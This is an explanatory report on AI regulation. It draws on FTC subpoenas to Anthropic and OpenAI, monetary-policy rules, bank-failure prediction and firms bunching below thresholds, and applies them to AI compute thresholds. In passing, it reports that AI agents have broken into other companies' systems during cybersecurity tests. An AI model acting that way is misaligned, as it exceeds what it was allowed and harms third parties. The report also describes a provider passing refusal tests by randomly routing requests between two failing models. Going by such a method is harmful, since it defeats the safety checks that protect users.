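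Two weeks later, the agency sent both companies subpoenas, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked about safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its share offering to investors.

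These demands are more informative than the European requests because they are expensive for the companies and politically awkward for the FTC, given that the president has resisted calls to slow AI down. They suggest that the FTC takes the incidents seriously. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already suggested in September that developers should be liable when their agents hack somebody during a cybersecurity test, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. But Ferguson also belongs to a White House group that Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

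Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC has not said whether it has found a violation or how it might respond to one. "Unfair or deceptive" is a standard with no numerical threshold, such as a FLOP count or test score. A company could read the investigation as a warning to improve its safeguards, or equally as a reason to make fewer public claims about safety, since that would leave fewer statements that could be found deceptive. The second response would be bad for outsiders who rely on those claims.

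American developers also have to judge several regulators at once. The White House asked for voluntary promises, the Commerce Department stopped two products, the FTC demanded documents, and, according to Engadget, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. In the models of central banking, there is one policymaker with one set of aims. A developer that treated the US government that way might average these signals and expect moderate strictness everywhere, even though some agencies are strict and others aren't.

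### What developers say they expect

Anthropic has given one public hint of its beliefs. Its share offering filing warned investors that it was likely to attract government attention and disproportionate regulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. This is weak evidence, because companies list as many risks as they can in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning also gives no numerical probability, so nobody can tell whether the June order or the FTC's subpoenas changed Anthropic's estimate.

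Mätzler's article comes closer, because he deals with the AI Office on behalf of providers, but it is one lawyer's reading and not a survey. To measure beliefs properly, a researcher could ask compliance staff at each frontier developer every few months how likely the regulator would be to act within a year if their company missed a reporting deadline or released a model with a known flaw. Comparing their answers before and after a fine would show how much they had learned from it. Staff might answer less candidly if they thought regulators would read their responses, so the researcher would have to keep the companies' names secret, which is hard with so few companies.

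## Do simple rules do better when nobody knows the right model?

A regulator doesn't know for certain which facts about an AI model make it dangerous, or how much weight each fact deserves. A tailored rule uses more facts than a simple one, so it should do better if the regulator has weighted them correctly. If the weights are wrong, the extra detail can make the rule worse. The best evidence comes from interest rates and bank failures, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

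### How a better fit can give worse predictions

Suppose a regulator wants to use a model's score on a hacking test to predict how much harm the model will do. The true annual harm, in millions of dollars, is ten times the score, plus or minus some random variation. Three past models scored 1, 2 and 3, and did harm of 12, 17 and 34.

The best straight line through these points misses them by 2, 4 and 2. A curve with one more adjustable number passes through all three exactly. A new model then scores 4, so its expected harm is 40. The line predicts 43 and the curve predicts 63. The curve does worse because it fits the luck in the old data as well as the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting.

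Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a Bank of England paper, explain the problem with a standard formula:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far off a method's predictions are on average across all the sets of past data it might have been given. Variance is how much the predictions change from one set to another. Noise is the random variation in outcomes that no method can predict.

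If luck has a standard deviation of 3 in the example, the errors in predicting harm at a score of 4 are these:

| How true harm grows with each extra point | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| By the same amount each time | 0 + 21 = 21 | 0 + 171 = 171 |
| By 6 more than the time before | 100 + 21 = 121 | 0 + 171 = 171 |
| By 9 more than the time before | 225 + 21 = 246 | 0 + 171 = 171 |

*Squared bias plus variance. Noise adds the same amount to both.*

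In the middle row, the line predicts better even though the curve has the right shape. With four past models at each score instead of one, both variances would fall to a quarter of their size and the curve would predict better, with an error of 43 against the line's 105. The line's advantage therefore depends on having little data and on the true relationship not being too sharply curved.

### A rule that is best in one model and harmful in another

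A regulator can also be wrong about what its own actions do. Suppose a central bank finds inflation e points away from its target and responds by moving policy r points for each point of error. Each point of policy removes b points of inflation by next year. Next year's error is then

e′ = (1 − b·r)·e.

If b is 1, the best choice is r = 1, which removes the whole error in a year. But if b is really 2.5, the same rule turns an error of 1 into −1.5, then 2.25, and inflation swings further from the target every year. A milder response of r = 0.6 shrinks the error in both cases, though it isn't the best choice in either. It leaves 40 per cent of the error if b is 1, and half of it, in the opposite direction, if b is 2.5.

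The bank can choose r in two main ways. It can give each theory a probability and minimise the average loss, or it can minimise the loss under whichever theory turns out worst, an approach called minimax. Here minimax gives r ≈ 0.57, which leaves 43 per cent of the error under either theory. Taylor and Williams (2010), in *Simple and Robust Rules for Monetary Policy*, warn that minimax can be very sensitive to one extreme theory. The drawback of averaging is that someone has to supply the probabilities.

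### Interest-rate rules across rival models

The best-known simple rule in economics is the Taylor rule, which the American economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y.

Here i is the short-term interest rate the central bank should set, π is inflation and π* is the inflation target. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its normal level, and r* is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that keeps the economy steady. Taylor set both r* and π* at 2 per cent. If inflation is 4 per cent and output is 1 per cent below normal, the rule gives 2 + 4 + 1 − 0.5 = 6.5 per cent.

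In *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (1998), Levin, Wieland and Williams tested rules in four models of the American economy. They looked for rules that kept output and inflation as steady as possible in one model, then checked how those rules did in the other three.

A "first-difference" rule did best. It uses the output gap and the past year's inflation to set the change in the interest rate instead of its level. More complicated rules, which also responded to other variables or older data, did hardly any better even in the model they were designed for, and they typically did poorly when Levin and colleagues tested them in another model. The first-difference rule stayed close to the best achievable result in all four models.

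This is good evidence against fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that every simple rule works well. Taylor-type rules are just as simple, and they did much worse than the first-difference rule in all four models.

All four models also assumed that people forecast the future rationally. Taylor and Williams describe another model in which people don't look ahead. In that model, rules that keep the interest rate close to its previous level, such as first-difference rules, can make the economy swing more and more wildly. So the rule that did best in 1998 was robust only across the models in the test.

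A larger exercise in 1999 compared five simple rules, including one from Rotemberg and Woodford, across nine models. Among the three rules that took account of the previous interest rate, theirs steadied output best in only one model, their own. Their rule has just three coefficients, but that didn't prevent it from being tuned too closely to one theory.

In *Simple Rules for Monetary Policy* (2003), Williams found that simple rules did nearly as well as the best possible policy in the Federal Reserve's own large model. Taylor and Williams report that, for a central bank that gives equal weight to inflation and output, simple rules kept the standard deviations of both within 0.1 percentage points of the best achievable.

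Relying on a wrong theory can make a policy perform much worse. In a 2008 study that Taylor and Williams discuss, the optimal policy was slightly better than two simple rules as long as people had rational expectations. When people instead learned from experience, the optimal policy did far worse, while the simple rules still performed well.

Taylor is reviewing his own rule, and Williams wrote or co-wrote many of the studies. But they acknowledge that the same optimal policy can be written as a rule in many ways, some of which might be more robust than the versions tested so far.

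The historical evidence cited for simple rules is weaker than the evidence from simulations. In the 1980s, central banks began setting interest rates closer to those given by the Taylor rule, at about the time inflation and output became steadier. One study of 21 countries attributed over 80 per cent of the improvement in nearly all of them to better monetary policy. But a US study attributed most of the improvement there to other causes, such as smaller shocks to the economy.

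They found that a good rule responds less to the output gap when estimates of the gap have larger errors. Economists often revise these estimates heavily. If the errors are large enough, it may be better to respond only to changes in the gap, which are easier to measure than its level. Likewise, a capability score that varies as much as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol should carry less weight than a reliable one, even if it measures something closer to the danger.

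### Ignored information and sudden turns

Critics such as the Swedish economist Lars Svensson think that simple rules ignore too much valuable information. Frederic Mishkin, another critic, gave the example of a central bank that sees a recession coming. A bank that follows the Taylor rule waits until output has fallen before it cuts interest rates, while a bank that uses everything it knows can cut them sooner.

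Taylor and Williams reply that adding information such as share prices or exchange rates to a simple rule brought negligible gains in simulations, even in models where those prices sometimes depart from economic fundamentals. The gains are small because a share-price boom also raises output and inflation, and the simple rule already responds to both. This is a good answer if the models contain the dangers that matter, but simulations can't show the value of information about a danger that the models leave out.

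In *Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, Isard, Laxton and Eliasson (1999) found that conventional simple rules do very poorly in moderately nonlinear models. In a linear model, a shock twice as large does twice the damage, so a rule that reacts a little late does only a little more harm. But damage may grow much faster than the shock in a nonlinear model, and a late response may be far too weak.

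Interest rates are a real example of this, because they can't fall much below zero. The Taylor rule may give a rate of −3 per cent in a deep recession, but the central bank has to stop near zero. Taylor and Williams note that after a large enough shock, monetary policy alone may not bring inflation back to its target. Researchers have proposed fairly simple repairs, such as cutting the rate straight to zero whenever the rule gives a rate below 1 per cent. But whoever writes such an exception has to know where the limit is.

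### Which measure predicted bank failures

In banking, simple and tailored rules can be tested against real disasters. Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with their owners' money, called capital, so that the owners bear the first losses. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but counts safer assets for less. Suppose two banks each have $1,000 billion in assets and $40 billion in capital, so both have leverage ratios of 4 per cent. If the first bank's assets have an average weight of 25 per cent and the second's 50 per cent, their risk-weighted ratios are 16 and 8 per cent. The first bank looks twice as safe on this measure, but the comparison depends on the weights being right.

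The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I in 1988, used five risk weights and ran to 30 pages. Basel II, agreed in 2004 shortly before the financial crisis, ran to 347 pages and encouraged banks to calculate risks with their own models.

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) examines whether banks' risk-weighted ratios or their leverage ratios would have given better warning of trouble. Of about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 later failed or needed government help. Their risk-weighted ratios weren't significantly different from those of the other banks, but their leverage ratios were lower by an average of 1.2 percentage points, a statistically significant difference.

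The result reversed among some 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio was a statistically significant predictor of failure in this group, and the leverage ratio was not. Haldane and Madouros suggest two explanations. Small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work. Or the leverage ratio may have lost its value as a warning because American banks already had to meet a minimum and could game it by buying riskier assets, which is a risk with any fixed threshold.

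They then tested whether complexity helps predict failure among these smaller banks when information is scarce. The complex method combined several measures of what supervisors usually check, which is capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity (how much cash or easily sold assets a bank holds). Simpler methods used one measure, and the simplest predicted the same chance of failure for every bank.

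Haldane and Madouros fitted each method to a random sample of banks, then used it to predict failures among 4,279 other banks. They did this 10,000 times for each sample size. This is called an out-of-sample test because the banks used to test a method are different from those used to fit it.

| Banks in the sample | Failures to expect in it | Result for the complex method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 5 | Worse than every single measure, and worse than predicting the same chance for all |
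| 1,000 | About 52 | Better than predicting the same chance for all, but worse than liquidity alone |

*Source: Haldane and Madouros; the middle column is calculated from the overall failure rate.*

With 100 banks, the complex method was estimating several weights from about five failures, so overfitting is unsurprising. The result for 1,000 banks is less helpful to a regulator than it looks, because a supervisor in 2006 would have had to pick liquidity, an excellent single measure in hindsight, from the list before seeing which banks failed. Haldane and Madouros acknowledge that choosing a good simple rule takes experience.

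Another experiment used artificial share prices generated from a known formula. With less than about two years of daily data, a simpler formula was better than the true one at forecasting how much prices would fluctuate, because the true one had more numbers to estimate. The true formula needed more than 400 years of data to beat a much simpler one.

Aikman and colleagues reached similar conclusions two years later. In their simulations, simple methods of setting capital did better mainly when data were limited and extreme losses were common. They also found that simple indicators often beat complex ones at predicting which large banks would fail. This is not independent confirmation, because Haldane and Madouros had drawn their analysis of large banks from early results by Gigerenzer and Kapadia, two of Aikman's co-authors.

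Aikman and colleagues also tested "fast-and-frugal trees", which consist of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and can stop after any of them. The trees predicted failures about as well as standard statistical methods that used more information, and they were easier to explain.

All these comparisons concern a single crisis. Another crisis might have favoured a different measure, for example if banks with plenty of capital had lost money on assets that everyone thought safe.

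### A hard limit when nobody knows what a developer will learn

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) derive a simple rule from theory alone in *Robust Technology Regulation*. Their model resembles the one in their later paper on speed limits, except that the developer learns only by scaling up, not by waiting. The paper's first version, from 2024, gives the FLOP used to train frontier models as an example of how far a technology has been scaled up. In the model, scaling up further is good for society if the technology is safe and bad if it is dangerous, and nobody knows at the start which it is.

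Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by letting the developer act freely up to a limit and forbidding anything beyond it. The limit is the level at which the regulator would stop if it ran the technology itself with only its own information.

As an invented example, let l be training compute in units of 10^26 FLOP, up to a maximum of 10. Society gains $40l billion if the technology is safe and loses $10l² billion if it is dangerous, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The developer counts all of the gain but only half of the harm.

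On these odds, society can expect 20l − 5l², which is highest at l = 2, where it equals $20 billion. The developer, if it learns nothing, maximises 20l − 2.5l² and goes on to l = 4, where society's expected gain is zero. What it learns can make the result much better or worse:

| What the developer learns | Society's expected result with no limit | With a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | +20 |
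| Just enough good news to keep going | −120 | +20 |
| The truth, before it starts | +200 | +40 |

*In billions of dollars, calculated for this example.*

Koh and Sanguanmoo call the middle row "weak optimism". As the developer scales up past l = 4 without seeing any sign of danger, it becomes slightly more confident, just enough to justify the next step. If the technology is dangerous, the developer may find out late or not at all. In the example, a dangerous technology has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the maximum undetected. Society does worse than if the developer had learned nothing.

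They think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because every year without a disaster makes the danger seem smaller. They also prove that, without a hard limit, the worst case can become arbitrarily bad if harm grows faster than benefit. In the example, doubling the maximum to 20 raises the loss caused by weak optimism from $120 billion to $320 billion.

As with the speed limit, a developer's decision to stop early is good for society too, so Koh and Sanguanmoo would neither tax nor subsidise progress below the limit. A subsidy would encourage the developer to continue after seeing bad news.

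The bottom row shows what the guarantee costs. If the developer knew the truth from the start, a limit of 2 would cost society $160 billion on average, because it would stop a safe technology far too soon.

The limit needn't stay fixed. The 2024 version had a hard quota and a fixed fee for taking part. The November 2025 version drops the fee and adjusts the limit according to the regulator's own information. In the example, if new evidence convinced the regulator that the chance of safety was 60 per cent, and it expected to learn nothing more, it would raise the limit to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 per cent, it would lower the limit to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

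In their later paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider another reason to go slowly, which is that researchers may find ways to make a dangerous technology safe in the meantime. A limit on speed still gives the best guarantee in that case.

The theory supports having a limit more strongly than it supports any particular number. Its guarantee holds however the developer learns, but not if the regulator's starting belief is wrong. If the chance that the technology is safe were really 20 per cent, a limit of 2 would give an expected loss of $16 billion, and the right limit would be 0.5. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which estimates of extreme risks from AI differed by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A regulator could set almost any limit, depending on which of those estimates it chose.

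Koh and Sanguanmoo also mention the compute thresholds in Europe and the United States as examples of quantity limits. The comparison is loose, because a developer may exceed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as long as it meets the duties that follow. Their theorem would apply more directly to a law that forbade larger training runs until the regulator allowed them. They say their results don't justify quantity limits in general, since governments can set them too strictly or too loosely.

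### How far this carries over to AI

Data is even scarcer for AI than it was for banks. Haldane and Madouros discarded any sample that contained no failures, since they couldn't fit a method to it. If "failure" meant a catastrophe as state law defines it, the whole record of frontier AI would contain none. AI agents have broken into other companies' systems, but no frontier model is known to have killed 50 people or done $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

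A regulator therefore has no data to estimate how much a hacking score, a biology score and open weights each add to the chance of catastrophe. If a tailored rule combines these factors in a formula, the importance it gives each one is somebody's judgement, however precise the numbers look. That is a good reason to distrust elaborate scoring systems for now.

The leverage ratio's record isn't yet a reason to trust compute thresholds. The ratio is well regarded because it distinguished 37 failed banks from the survivors, and nobody can run that comparison for training compute. Haldane and Madouros also used the failures to calculate that a leverage ratio of about 4 per cent would have produced the fewest errors, counting both missed failures and false alarms. Lawmakers had no similar evidence when they chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

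The compute threshold also relies heavily on the theory that better models come from larger training runs. GPT-5 was probably an exception. The threshold used a single number but was still tuned to one model of the world, much like Rotemberg and Woodford's interest-rate rule.

The evidence also doesn't favour compute over a capability test. A rule that covers any model able to break into a well-protected network depends on one fact, just as a FLOP threshold does. Overfitting is much more of a danger when a regulator combines many measures and adjusts their weights to past cases than when it measures one important ability directly. However, a single test may miss abilities its designers never thought of.

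A short list of criteria might keep most of the advantages of a simple rule. For example, a law could cover any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model below that threshold that passed a specified hacking test. Kestrel, the hypothetical model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall below the threshold but be covered because of the hacking test. Such a rule has no weights to estimate. If either training compute or the hacking test turned out to be a poor guide to danger, the rule would miss fewer dangerous models than one based on that measure alone, though it would also cover more harmless ones.

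The possibility of abrupt progress weakens the case for any rule based on past experience, whether simple or complicated. In the hacking example, the line predicted harm of 43 from a model with a score of 4, and the curve predicted 63. If models at that level could suddenly attack many networks at once and the true figure were 4,000, the difference between the two predictions would hardly matter. An AI regulator may not get another chance after a bad forecast, as central banks usually do, or have their decades of data from ordinary years to improve the next one.

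Taylor and Williams call a policy "fault tolerant" if a somewhat wrong setting does little damage. By that standard, a compute threshold that triggers only reporting and testing is safer than one that determines whether a developer may release a model, because nobody yet has the data to tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.

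## How do firms behave near a fixed line?

Lawmakers based the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds on models whose developers had no legal reason to care how much compute they used. Now that legal duties depend on that amount, some developers will consider those duties when deciding how much compute to use. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England, described the general problem in 1975 when he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control.

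When a measure becomes a target, it gets worse only to the extent that people can change it without also changing the outcome that matters. The common short version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is therefore too strong.

Suppose ten models lie just below 10^26 FLOP and ten just above. Two of the lower ten and six of the upper ten are dangerous, in that they can break into a well-protected network. A law then puts duties on models above 10^26 FLOP, and the developers of four of the six dangerous ones replace them with equally capable models that use slightly less compute and fall below the line. Now 6 of the 14 models below the line are dangerous (43 per cent), against 2 of the 6 above it (33 per cent). An official who still assumes that models above the line are more likely to be dangerous will inspect the safer group. Efficiency gains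 also weaken the link between compute and danger, even when no one is trying to avoid the law.

Firms can respond to a threshold in three ways. Saltmarsh, the hypothetical developer, plans translation work that would take Kestrel from 8 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^26. It could trim the work to keep the total at 9.9 × 10^25, do all the work and report a lower total, or get the same improvement in a way that the law doesn't count.

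If Saltmarsh does less, customers get a worse translator, but the public faces no extra danger. Misreporting and uncounted routes are worse for safety because they add to M, the term in the loss formula for dangerous models that the trigger misses. Audits can catch misreporting, but they don't help with uncounted routes, where the reported total is true but the measure is too narrow.

### Counting the firms just under a line

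Economists detect avoidance by looking for "bunching", an excess of firms just below a threshold. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, so researchers can use the number of firms at sizes further from the threshold to predict how many should be near it. If there are more firms than predicted just below the threshold and fewer just above, firms are probably avoiding it. The more firms that bunch, and the further they shrink to do so, the more the duties must cost them.

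Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, applied this idea to France, where many labour laws start at 50 employees. A firm of that size must, among other things, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff. In tax records covering about 200,000 manufacturing firms between 1995 and 2007, the number of firms falls sharply between 49 and 50 employees.

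To estimate the cost, they assumed that abler managers run larger firms, and that without the laws the number of firms with n employees would be proportional to n^(−β). A one-off cost of crossing the line would produce a bulge at 49 and a gap above it, but it would not reduce the number of much larger firms. An extra cost per worker makes every firm above the line smaller. This multiplies the number of firms at each larger size by

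T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)),

where τ is one plus the extra cost as a share of wages, and θ describes how fast output grows with staff. They took θ to be 0.8. If β is 1.8, for illustration, an extra cost of 2.3 per cent gives T ≈ 0.91, or about 9 per cent fewer firms at every larger size. A small cost can therefore leave a visible mark.

Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the rules at 2.3 per cent of wages. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, because French wages don't easily fall to absorb the cost and some people lose their jobs. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3 per cent. Workers lose most, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages and escape the duties. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2017), in *Size-based regulations and firm growth*, claimed more narrowly that the rules may reduce output in French manufacturing by over 3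 per cent.

But many of the firms that declared 49 employees may have had more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted employees from payroll records, where false entries carry heavy fines, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than their payroll records showed rose from about 50 to 70 per cent at the threshold. Understating by one suddenly became common among firms with 50 employees, by two among firms with 51, and so on, a pattern that honest mistakes wouldn't produce.

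Misreporting carried little risk because inspectors gave little attention to a number that had no effect on a firm's tax. The labour laws used a different definition of size, which is hard to calculate. The declared figure was often the only one a trade union could look up, so compliance came to depend on it. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from around 25 to 60 per cent once the declared size passed 49.

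Garicano and colleagues had also looked at payroll data and found a less distinct jump. They argued that their estimate still holds because it depends mainly on the shortage of firms at all larger sizes. Askenazy and colleagues answer that such estimates assume firms above the line obey the law, and many don't. The payroll records are strong evidence that the spike came mostly from firms underreporting their headcount. The cost to the economy remains uncertain, since a firm that only pretends to have 49 employees produces as much as before.

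So a cluster of reported compute totals just below an AI threshold would not show that developers had trained smaller models. To find out, a researcher would need a second record kept for another purpose, like the French employers' payroll records. Chip logs or electricity bills might work.

American banks face similar thresholds. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, put extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and still more on those above $50 billion. The economists Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao used the bunching of banks below these thresholds to estimate what the duties cost. They found that the cost was substantial but well below what the banks had claimed, which is useful to any regulator that has to rely on companies for cost figures.

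### Gaming a complicated rule

A complicated rule can close some of these gaps. A bank that must meet only a leverage ratio can swap government bonds for risky loans without changing the ratio. Risk weights should prevent this, but Basel II let banks estimate the risks with their own models if supervisors approved the models.

Under the Basel II formula, with its standard assumptions for company loans, a loan with a 1 per cent chance of default within a year has a risk weight of about 92 per cent. If the bank estimates the chance at 0.5 per cent, the weight falls to about 70 per cent. On $100 billion of such loans, the capital requirement drops from $7.4 billion to $5.6 billion.

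A supervisor would struggle to prove that the lower estimate is wrong. If the bank has 200 such loans, the true chance of default is 1 per cent, and the borrowers default independently, the bank will see one default or none, as its model predicts, in about 40 per cent of years.

Banks appear to have used this freedom. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied loans in Germany and found that banks using their own models systematically understated risk, and that banks with more to gain understated it more. Large banks benefited from the new system at the expense of smaller ones.

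A simple threshold is therefore easiest to avoid for firms close to it, and for those that can get what they want by means the threshold doesn't count. A rule based on a firm's own estimates gives every firm it covers some room to understate its risk, and gives the most to firms that can afford specialists. If a risk score multiplies four estimates and a company lowers each by 10 per cent, the score falls by about a third, though each estimate still looks reasonable.

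Kwak, writing on the economics blog The Baseline Scenario, thought that more complicated systems might offer more opportunities for gaming, but he considered the shortage of data a bigger problem.

The closest equivalent in AI is the safety framework that a large developer writes for itself under the American state laws. The AI case is probably worse than this comparison suggests. Bank supervisors had to approve the models, and they could compare predictions with actual defaults over many years. The state laws don't require anyone to approve a developer's danger thresholds, and catastrophes are so rare that not having had one is little evidence of whether the developer understated the risk.

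### Passing a test by mixing two failures

In the formal model of *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and gets a licence whose value depends on test results. The regulator wants compliant providers to expect a profit, and rule-breaking providers to stay away because they expect no more than their fee back.

Suppose a service must refuse at least 90 per cent of dangerous requests about hacking and at least 90 per cent of those about biology. Model A refuses all the hacking requests but only 85 per cent of the biology ones, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to A or B at random will refuse 92.5 per cent of each kind and pass, without improving either model. Its customers may be no safer, because someone who repeats a refused request may get an answer the next time.

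No licence can exclude A and B but admit the mixture. If E(A) and E(B) are the amounts that the first two providers expect, and neither exceeds the fee C, then the provider that mixes them expects

½·E(A) + ½·E(B) ≤ C,

and it stays away too. The paper proves a general result. Apart from a technical condition about borderline cases, a regulator can sort providers perfectly if and only if every random mixture of prohibited behaviours is itself prohibited.

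A checklist usually fails this condition if missing any one item means failing overall. The regulator can fix this by prohibiting the mixtures as well, but that would exclude an honest provider whose single model refuses 92.5 per cent of both kinds of request, because its results look the same as a mixture's. Alternatively, the regulator can set a threshold for the average of the two refusal rates, since a mixture's average can't be higher than that of the best model in it. But a model that refuses every hacking request and only 80 per cent of the biology requests would then pass.

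In a simulation, a regulator prohibited three patterns of test results and checked for each separately. A provider that mixed the three in equal parts got a licence. When the regulator also checked for mixtures, the provider did not apply for one.

This argument supports simple test scores over checklists, but it doesn't extend to compute thresholds. In the model, the regulator can't see inside a company, so it could not enforce a rule about training compute. The experiments used pictures of birds and simulated data, a setting very different from frontier AI.

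### A weak duty on one firm in the chain

A developer may also do less safety work because the law requires another company to do it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its model for a use such as medicine. In the simplest version, the general-purpose developer brings the model to safety level s₀ at a cost of s₀². The specialist then raises it to s₁ at a cost of (s₁ − s₀)². Customers pay for safety, so revenue equals s₁, and the two companies share it. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

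If they share the revenue equally, the results are these:

| Minimum safety level | Safety after the general developer's work | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4, specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6, specialist only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

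*Calculated from the formulas in the paper.*

With no rule, each company does half of the safety work. Once the specialist has to reach a minimum of 0.4, the general developer can stop doing any. The specialist then does all of it, because a small profit is better than none. The general developer loses a little revenue but saves more in costs. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

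The paper proves that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum lowers safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The drop may be small. In one example, where the companies also bargain over their shares, safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

A stricter minimum for the specialist raises safety, but the general developer takes the gain and leaves the specialist with nothing. Suitable minimums for both companies make both better off, as in the last row. To set them, however, the regulator has to know roughly what safety costs each company.

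All this assumes that safety is a single number everyone can see, that customers pay for it, and that both companies obey the rules. If customers paid nothing for safety, the general developer would have done no safety work, so a weak rule could not have reduced it. The compute thresholds now in force don't create the arrangement that backfires, because they put duties on the general developer. Rules would be more likely to backfire if a government regulated only the uses of AI.

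### Have AI developers stopped just short?

Developers publish too few compute figures for anyone outside to run a proper bunching test, especially for the leading closed models.

Even complete figures might not show whether firms avoid crossing a threshold. Kumar and Manning counted 54 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023 and four above 10^25. If the number of models still falls at that rate as compute rises, then with about 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025, there should be about seven between 7 × 10^24 and 10^25. There could easily be ten by chance, so a researcher would have to find about a dozen before suspecting avoidance. No test was possible at the American line because only two models were above it.

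The figures would also have to be accurate. Garicano and colleagues show that when measured firm sizes are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.65, the bulge below a threshold is almost impossible to see. Outsiders' estimates for closed models may well be that far off. The EU's AI Office has access to records, so it is better placed to look for a bulge.

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and the commercial reasons that Epoch AI gives are enough to explain this. No American compute threshold was in force when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the lower compute is not clear evidence that OpenAI was avoiding one.

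### Does avoiding the line still mean a weaker model?

In response to worries about avoidance, Heim and Koessler argued that a developer who cuts compute also gets a weaker model, if its methods stay the same. The loss depends on how far above the line the model would have been. Under the capability formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a developer that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would lose only about 0.02 capability points by stopping at 10^26. A developer that planned a run of 10^27 FLOP would lose 0.39 points, about 70 per cent of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

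A firm therefore gives up little by doing less to avoid a threshold that its model would barely exceed, but much more if the model would be far above it. This is a reason to set the line well below the frontier and keep the duties light, so that firms building the most capable models would have to give up a lot to escape the rules.

The condition about methods has become harder to meet since reasoning techniques arrived. A developer that adopts them can match its last model and end up below a threshold, but it will still fall behind a rival that uses the same techniques with ten times the compute.

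The reply still works for companies competing to have the best model, because they can't stay under a fixed line for long. It works less well for safety, because a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if a rival's model is better at it.

How many developers try to avoid a threshold will also depend on the duty it triggers. Saltmarsh would hardly redesign Kestrel to avoid filing a short report. But if crossing the threshold delayed the release by six months, Saltmarsh might well trim the translation work or look for a way to improve the model that the law didn't count.

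## When is a tailored rule worth its cost?

A detailed law costs more to write, read and apply than a simple one. The detail is worth the cost if it prevents enough mistakes, such as requiring expensive tests for harmless models or allowing dangerous ones to be released untested. Economists and lawyers have compared these costs since the 1970s. Their results apply to AI only by analogy, but they support tailoring more strongly than the evidence on bank failures did, because there are few frontier developers and each decision about them matters a great deal.

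### What detail costs

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares government agencies' rules by how well people comply with them, how often they give the wrong result, and how much they cost to write and to apply. Diver loosely adapted these criteria from the list of costs in Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner's 1974 economic analysis of legal rulemaking.

His example is the retirement of airline pilots. A pilot should stop flying when the expected cost of accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. A government could bar everyone over 60, as the American rule of the time did. It could bar anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. The first is a simple rule, the second a standard and the third a tailored rule. Saltmarsh, the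 hypothetical developer, might face any of these with its model Kestrel.

The age limit is the clearest of the three, but it grounds many safe pilots. The tables may sort pilots well, but they are laborious to use. Exceptions don't solve the problem. An exception for pilots who are "reasonably healthy" is vague, and one for pilots who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but poorly predicts who flies safely. Diver adds that handling requests for exceptions can use up much of the work a simple rule saves. The EU could have the same problem if every provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP contested the model's classification. The European Commission would then have to assess each model individually, and the threshold would save it little work.

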